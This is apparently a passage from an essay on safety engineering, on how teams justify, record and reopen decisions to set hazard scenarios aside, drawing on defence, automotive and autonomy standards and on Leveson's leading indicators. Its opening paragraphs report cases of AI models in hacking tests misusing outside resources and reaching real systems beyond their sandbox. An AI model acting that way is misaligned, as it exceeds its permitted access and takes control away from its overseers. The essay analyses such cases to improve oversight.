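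That rule is hard to follow during a capability test, because the developer has to choose the sandbox before it learns from the test what the model can do. It therefore has to choose one secure enough for the strongest model it could plausibly have built. Experts may disagree about the result even after the test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

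Anthropic knew that its older precautions were becoming inadequate for its newer models. In an April 2026 risk report, it described Claude Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than any earlier model, including at working around restrictions. That month it also began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had reconsidered its assumptions about its own systems, but not its assumption that its partners' test environments were isolated from real systems.

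The incidents are weaker evidence that growing capability was the cause. Anthropic says the models used only basic techniques, so an older model might have done the same in an open environment. The first known incident came 11 months after Anthropic began running hacking tests, but that could be because earlier models were too weak or because they never had the opportunity.

Newer models can also behave better. The most recent of the three models in the July disclosure stopped when it identified its target as real, while the oldest carried on. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that, in a later test with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8 per cent of scenarios and the best-behaved newer models did so in less than 2 per cent. Better behaviour reduces the risk, but in the invented table the better-behaved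 model still causes ten times as many incidents as the earlier one because it succeeds much more often.

Developers also have little time between models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A team that reviewed its isolation assumptions once a year could have tested all three in a sandbox chosen for an older model.

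## Rules and methods for justifying and reopening a decision

No rule required anyone at Anthropic or its partner to show that a test environment was closed before a model ran in it. In older branches of engineering, standards specify what teams need to show before they set a loss scenario aside. These requirements differ considerably between standards, and a decision that meets them can still go out of date without anyone noticing.

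### A signature before exposure

The US Department of Defense relies on named officials to accept the risk that remains after engineers have addressed hazards. Under its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers should eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk of the others. The current text, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), defers to the department's acquisition instructions on who may accept the remaining risk. Under the 2015 instruction, higher risk levels in the matrix shown earlier require acceptance by higher-ranking officials.

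| Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | Component Acquisition Executive, the senior buyer for a whole service such as the Army |
| Serious | Program Executive Officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Medium or low | Program Manager, who runs the programme |

For high and serious risks, a representative of the system's future users also has to agree.

The official has to accept the risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. Under the previous edition of the standard, officials had to accept only the risk left after a programme had applied or exhausted all its safeguards, and they had to do so only once. That did not suit tests of unfinished systems, which may endanger a crew long before the last safeguard is in place. The department changed its policy in March 2007, and the new edition dropped this concept of remaining risk.

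A programme therefore cannot rely on safeguards it plans to add later. If Uber had followed this rule, someone would have had to accept the risk of testing with one operator before the first such drive, and would presumably have asked how that operator would stay attentive. The rule would have helped Anthropic less, because it covers only known hazards and the testers believed their environment was closed.

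The weak point is the likelihood rating, because it determines who can accept the risk. If analysts rate a catastrophic mishap "remote", the risk is serious and the decision goes to an executive above the programme. If they rate it "improbable", the risk is medium and the programme manager can accept it alone. Leveson thinks analysts seldom have grounds to use "improbable", yet that rating can leave the decision to a manager who is also responsible for the schedule and budget and so has a strong interest in avoiding delay.

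The Department of Defense also warns that a safeguard suited to one engineering discipline may create hazards in another. An official should therefore consult engineers from the other disciplines before accepting a risk because of a particular safeguard.

### Criteria for known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, which covers shortcomings in a vehicle's intended behaviour, requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria before release for how much remaining risk it considers reasonable. A criterion could be that the vehicle causes no more injuries per mile than a careful human driver. The manufacturer then has to show that the vehicle meets its criteria.

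The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers can reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where people use the vehicle. They have to look for the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. Nobody has considered these scenarios, so there is no decision about them for a reviewer to question.

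A manufacturer can still estimate how much danger the unknown scenarios pose. Suppose its criterion allows one dangerous event per 100,000 hours. If events really happen at that rate, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no event) = e^(−T/100,000)

This falls to 5 per cent at about 300,000 hours. A manufacturer that wants 95 per cent confidence has to drive for 300,000 hours without an event, which would take 100 vehicles driving ten hours a day about 300 days. Strictly speaking, it would have to start again after every software update that changes how the vehicle drives. Manufacturers therefore rely partly on simulation and on arguments about what an update could have affected.

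Engineers also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who looks at a phone while the automation steers. A warning in the manual is not enough to set a scenario aside if the manufacturer can expect drivers to ignore it. This requirement is relevant to the dispute over whether Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, but it does not settle the dispute, because the standard does not specify when a warning is enough and when the software should refuse to switch on.

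It also leaves the choice of numerical criteria to the manufacturer. Two companies could follow the same procedure, choose criteria that differ by a factor of ten and reach opposite conclusions about the same scenario. An outsider can compare their conclusions only if both companies publish their criteria.

### Exclusions in the safety case

UL 4600 requires developers of autonomous products to build a safety case that addresses the standard's long lists of topics. Developers may leave out some topics that do not fit their product, but they must state and justify each omission, and an independent assessor examines the result.

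The developer of the invented shuttle would have to state in the safety case that the shuttle does not run in snow, and support this with evidence. The assessor could then ask who cancels the service and what happens if snow starts during a trip. The developer would have trouble answering, because the shuttle record contained only a sentence about visible lane markings.

The rule is most useful for decisions that teams make without discussing them. For example, a team that buys a lane-keeping system that depends on painted lines has ruled out driving in snow, which covers the lines. If the standard's list of topics includes weather, the team has to notice that choice and defend it. However, the lists cannot include every topic, and the standard sets no numerical limit on risk. An assessor who knows less about the product than the developer does may also accept a weak reason.

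Justifying an exclusion early also leaves developers time to change the design. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches. Many carmakers assemble the safety argument at the end of development from existing documents, while UL 4600 lends itself to building the product around the safety case. A developer who has to justify leaving out snow in the first month can still choose a different sensor, but by the last month can do little more than look for a good reason to leave it out.

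### A separate argument for operation outside the domain

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* deals most directly with the phrase "outside the domain". In the current version, 1.1, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask developers to define an operational domain model. This is the equivalent of what carmakers call the ODD, but it also covers robots, ships and medical devices.

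Developers then have to check that the model is detailed enough. A model of an office that lists only "doors" doesn't distinguish glass doors, which a robot's laser sensor may not detect. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, a model that lists only "people" doesn't distinguish children from adults. In both cases, the team could believe that it had covered everything in the domain.

One example in the guidance is a table of what a robot might do when an object blocks its path. Hawkins and colleagues mark it "not possible" for the robot to change course to avoid an object it has not noticed. This is a sound use of "not applicable" because any reader can check the logic. They also record in the table that a robot that stops and waits may cause an obstruction. A team that followed this example would have listed the blocked ambulance bay as a hazard from the start.

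The safety case has to support two claims, that the system is sufficiently safe inside its domain and that it remains so outside. A scenario outside the domain therefore stays in the analysis, but under the second claim. To support that claim, the developer has to:

1. describe the surroundings outside the domain and look for hazards there, for example with STPA;
2. show that the system recognises the boundary;
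3. check the transitions between automated and human control at the boundary;
4. choose what the system should do outside, justify the choice and verify that the system does it.

Recognising the boundary is hard. A farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow has to decide what to do in sleet. A car may have no instrument that measures rainfall precisely, so its designers might treat the fastest wiper setting as a sign of too much rain. That works if the wipers reach this setting before the rain reaches the limit. Sensors are also slow and inaccurate, so designers add a margin. For example, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might turn back at 12 km/h.

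The developer has to consider four cases, in which the system approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside or re-enters the domain. In each case, the system might react too early or too late, misjudge whether it has reached the boundary, or keep an old judgement for the wrong length of time. That makes 12 combinations to check, whereas the shuttle record has a single ODD statement.

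Outside the domain, the safest response may be to return to it, stop or hand over to a person. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to regain steady control of the steering. Even the slow shuttle would travel almost 200 metres in that time. A developer who writes "the operator takes over" therefore has to show that the system can stay safe for at least that long.

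The guidance also asks developers to document which risks each stakeholder is prepared to bear. It notes that the people who accept a risk are often not the people exposed to it. Engineers decide whether the risk from an automated car is acceptable, but passengers and other road users get hurt if the engineers are wrong. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to record and communicate the basis for their decision, which would inform a cyclist about the risk but give the cyclist no say in whether to accept it.

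Most of this dates from the first version, which Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) published under the same title. That version already divided the safety case into claims about operation inside and outside the domain, and it listed the same activities for operation outside. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly changes the verification stage. It renames and redescribes some of the documents that developers produce at this stage and updates the pattern for arguing that the system meets its safety requirements. The guidance lists only minor changes elsewhere, so a developer who used the first version to set a scenario aside probably does not need to redo the decision, but should check the test evidence against the revised verification stage.

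The guidance has three limits. It assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". It covers one system at a time, so a developer who follows it closely could still overlook a line of robotaxis waiting behind one that has broken down. It also covers only work done before a system enters service, but many of the assumptions behind a disposition fail later.

### Watching the assumptions

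In 2015, Leveson proposed detecting such failures with what she calls assumption-based leading indicators. A leading indicator gives a warning before an accident, whereas an injury count records past harm. She restated the idea in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), arguing that most accidents follow a change, either planned or gradual and unplanned, that made one of the designers' assumptions false. Analysts should therefore collect the assumptions during the hazard analysis and decide how to tell if one stops being true.

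The method also includes actions that help keep an assumption true and actions that prepare for its failure. For example, the shuttle team's acceptance of the cyclist scenario assumed an attentive operator. Regular breaks would help the operator stay attentive, and a lower speed at dusk would limit the harm if the operator's attention lapsed. As an indicator, the team could measure how much of each trip the operator spends looking away from the road. This would give a warning before any cyclist was in danger, unlike the team's own reopening event, a late or missed intervention.

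Leveson's example is the supposedly inert catalyst described earlier. In 2014, it reacted with the liquid operators were using to warm up a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, and the reactor exploded. Nobody had retested the catalyst after its composition changed.

Chemical companies often use leaks as a warning sign, but Leveson argues that leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades. At Moerdijk, any change in the catalyst would have been a useful indicator. Using it would have required little more than a rule that a new composition triggers a new test. Leveson also asks whether the Moerdijk designers never saw the information from earlier incidents at other Shell plants, or saw it and thought it did not apply to their plant. The accident report does not answer this, so it does not show whether they overlooked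 the scenario or set it aside.

The method works only for assumptions that someone has written down. A team that never thought of the catalyst as an assumption would have had no reason to watch it. Leveson accepts this and argues that teams need a hazard analysis method that reveals assumptions. She proposes STPA, but it is her own method, so an independent comparison of how many assumptions different methods find would help.

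### A life cycle for the safety argument

Loba and colleagues describe how a whole safety argument can change over time. Developers start with a general template and adapt it to their vehicle by filling in details, adding missing parts and removing parts that do not apply. Once the vehicle is in service, they monitor the argument and revise it when necessary.

The example in the paper concerns automated trucks that drive between logistics centres. Their domain includes motorways and slip roads but not heavy snowfall. The argument has to show that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves this domain, and it rests on three claims:

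- the truck correctly measures conditions such as the type of road and the snowfall;
- it recognises from these measurements that it has left the domain;
- it then carries out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition.

The template contained only the claims about measuring and recognising, so a team could have completed it by showing that the truck recognised it was in heavy snow, even if it then kept driving. Loba and colleagues add a claim about the manoeuvre and comment that such a gap suggests a fault in the template itself.

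The developers monitor these claims with safety performance indicators, a concept from UL 4600. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and a breach of the limit casts doubt on a particular claim. For the trucks, one indicator could be how often they fail to detect heavy snowfall, and another could be how often the manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition. After a breach, the developers look for the cause. They may then change the sensors, narrow the domain and revise the argument to match. If the cause was an error in the template, they also correct the template for later projects.

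The team may also conclude that the limit was wrong and adjust it. This can be reasonable early in a vehicle's service, because the first limits are partly guesswork. But a team under pressure can simply raise the limit until nothing breaches it, so someone outside the team should have to approve the change.

Removing a part of the template is the step most like marking a scenario "not applicable". The example does not include this step, and the paper gives no rule for recording why a part was irrelevant. A developer who adopts the life cycle should add such a rule, because a later team cannot easily reconsider a claim that is no longer in the argument. The paper also reports no trial on a real fleet, so it shows how developers could connect field data to an argument but not how reliably they would do so.

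### Three exits in 5,000 hours

Suppose a team accepts the risk that its shuttles will occasionally leave their domain, for instance when snow covers the lane markings during a trip. It assumes that this happens at most once per 10,000 hours of driving. In the first 5,000 hours, the shuttles record three exits. This is above the assumed rate, which gives the team reason to reopen its decision.

If the assumption is true, the team should expect no more than

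μ = 5,000/10,000 = 0.5 exits

Three is six times as many, but rare events sometimes come close together by chance. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible number of events, k, when they happen independently at a constant average rate:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

| Exits in 5,000 hours | Probability at the assumed rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% |
| 1 | 30.3% |
| 2 | 7.6% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% |

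If the true rate were as high as the assumption allows, the team would therefore see three or more exits in only about one in 70 such periods, and even less often if the rate were lower. This makes the assumption too doubtful to rely on without another look, so the team reopens the decision. The 1.4 per cent is not the probability that the assumption is true, which would also depend on how good the original evidence was.

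The team should choose how many exits will trigger a review before it sees the data, or it may be tempted to explain the exits away. If it reopened the decision after two exits, it would have a 9 per cent chance of a needless review. That may be acceptable if a review takes a few days and the scenario could kill someone. The team also has to decide whether the shuttles may keep running during the review, since the acceptance that allowed them to run is now in doubt.

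The formula assumes that exits are independent, so the 1.4 per cent would be wrong if a single snowfall took three shuttles out of their domain on the same afternoon. The team should still reopen the decision, because it would have learned that one event can make much of the fleet leave its domain at once.

### What a count of exits can miss

A low count can be misleading. The next table shows the chance, in three invented cases, that the team records three exits within 5,000 hours and therefore reopens the decision.

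| True exits per 10,000 hours | Share that the shuttles detect | Expected records in 5,000 hours | Chance of reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 6 | All | 3 | 58% |
| 6 | 1 in 3 | 1 | 8% |

Even with perfect detection, the team has a 42 per cent chance of missing a rate six times as high as it assumed. If the shuttles detect only a third of their exits, the team will probably not notice the higher rate. The worse the shuttles are at detecting exits, the fewer they record and the safer they appear. For example, a count based on Tesla's alerts for poor visibility would have missed some of the most important exits.

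Loba and colleagues' indicator for undetected snowfall addresses this problem, but a truck cannot count the snowfalls that its sensors miss. The developers need a second source, such as weather stations or people who review a random sample of the recordings. For the shuttles, someone could compare the log with the campus weather record once a week, which would take little time and let the team estimate the share in the second column.

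Waiting for exits can also mean waiting for someone to get hurt. Suppose that one exit in 20 injures a person. By the time the team has recorded three, the probability of at least one injury is

1 − (19/20)³ ≈ 14%

For a scenario that could kill hundreds of people, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, even one event is too many.

The team can get an earlier warning by tracking how close the shuttles come to leaving their domain. It could count the days when snow began within half an hour of the last trip, or when the dispatcher cancelled the service later than planned. Such near misses are more common than exits, so the team can learn faster and without anyone being in danger. They are weaker evidence of a bad assumption about the weather, because a run of late cancellations may come from one inexperienced dispatcher, though that would be worth finding out too.

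### When the record becomes a formality

These rules and methods all produce documents, and Leveson objects in her 2026 paper that people can write documents without changing anything. When a company analyses safety after finishing most of the design, a serious problem is so expensive to fix that everyone hopes not to find one. Analysts then try to show that the system is safe or that the problems they have found need no major redesign. According to Leveson, assurance becomes "a pro forma effort", and companies accept unsafe designs.

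Leveson's example is the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. She cites the 2009 report of the official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, which concluded that the people responsible for assurance had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for features that might be unsafe. People who have already decided what the answer should be can fill in every field of a disposition record without learning anything.

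Leveson calls the case "unfortunately typical". One inquiry cannot show how common the problem is, but other evidence suggests that it is not unique. At Moerdijk, inspectors visited once a year to check that Shell had the right documented procedures, and made only a few spot checks of whether anyone followed them. Loba and colleagues, who also cite the Nimrod, warn that teams who collect evidence first tend to build their argument around whatever they have. They present a safety argument as a way for companies and managers to avoid liability. This gives companies a good reason to write one, but an author who expects to defend it in court may be reluctant to write down doubts.

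A thorough analysis can also miss something. Leveson describes a study of a fertiliser plant in which an experienced team used HAZOP, a standard method for finding deviations from normal operation. The analysis led to 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked the results. The team still missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. This was an oversight rather than a case of treating the analysis as a formality, but a manager who judged the analysis by its length could not have detected either problem.

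Reviewers can examine a decision only if someone recorded it. The Nimrod inquiry could criticise the aircraft's assurance partly because it had documents to examine. In the AI tests, a reviewer would have had no entry to question until something went wrong. Leveson objects to safety analysis that comes too late and aims to confirm a decision the company has already made. She does not dispute the need for records, since her own indicators depend on written assumptions.

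A record still makes a review possible without ensuring that one happens, as Boeing's written assumption about pilots showed. An entry is more likely to be useful if it specifies what observation would prove it wrong and names someone who will look for that observation and has the authority to stop the system. The next team learns very little from "The shuttle does not run in snow." They can check the entry if it adds that the dispatcher cancels the service when the forecast mentions snow, that someone compares the log with the weather record every week, and that three exits in 5,000 hours reopen the decision.
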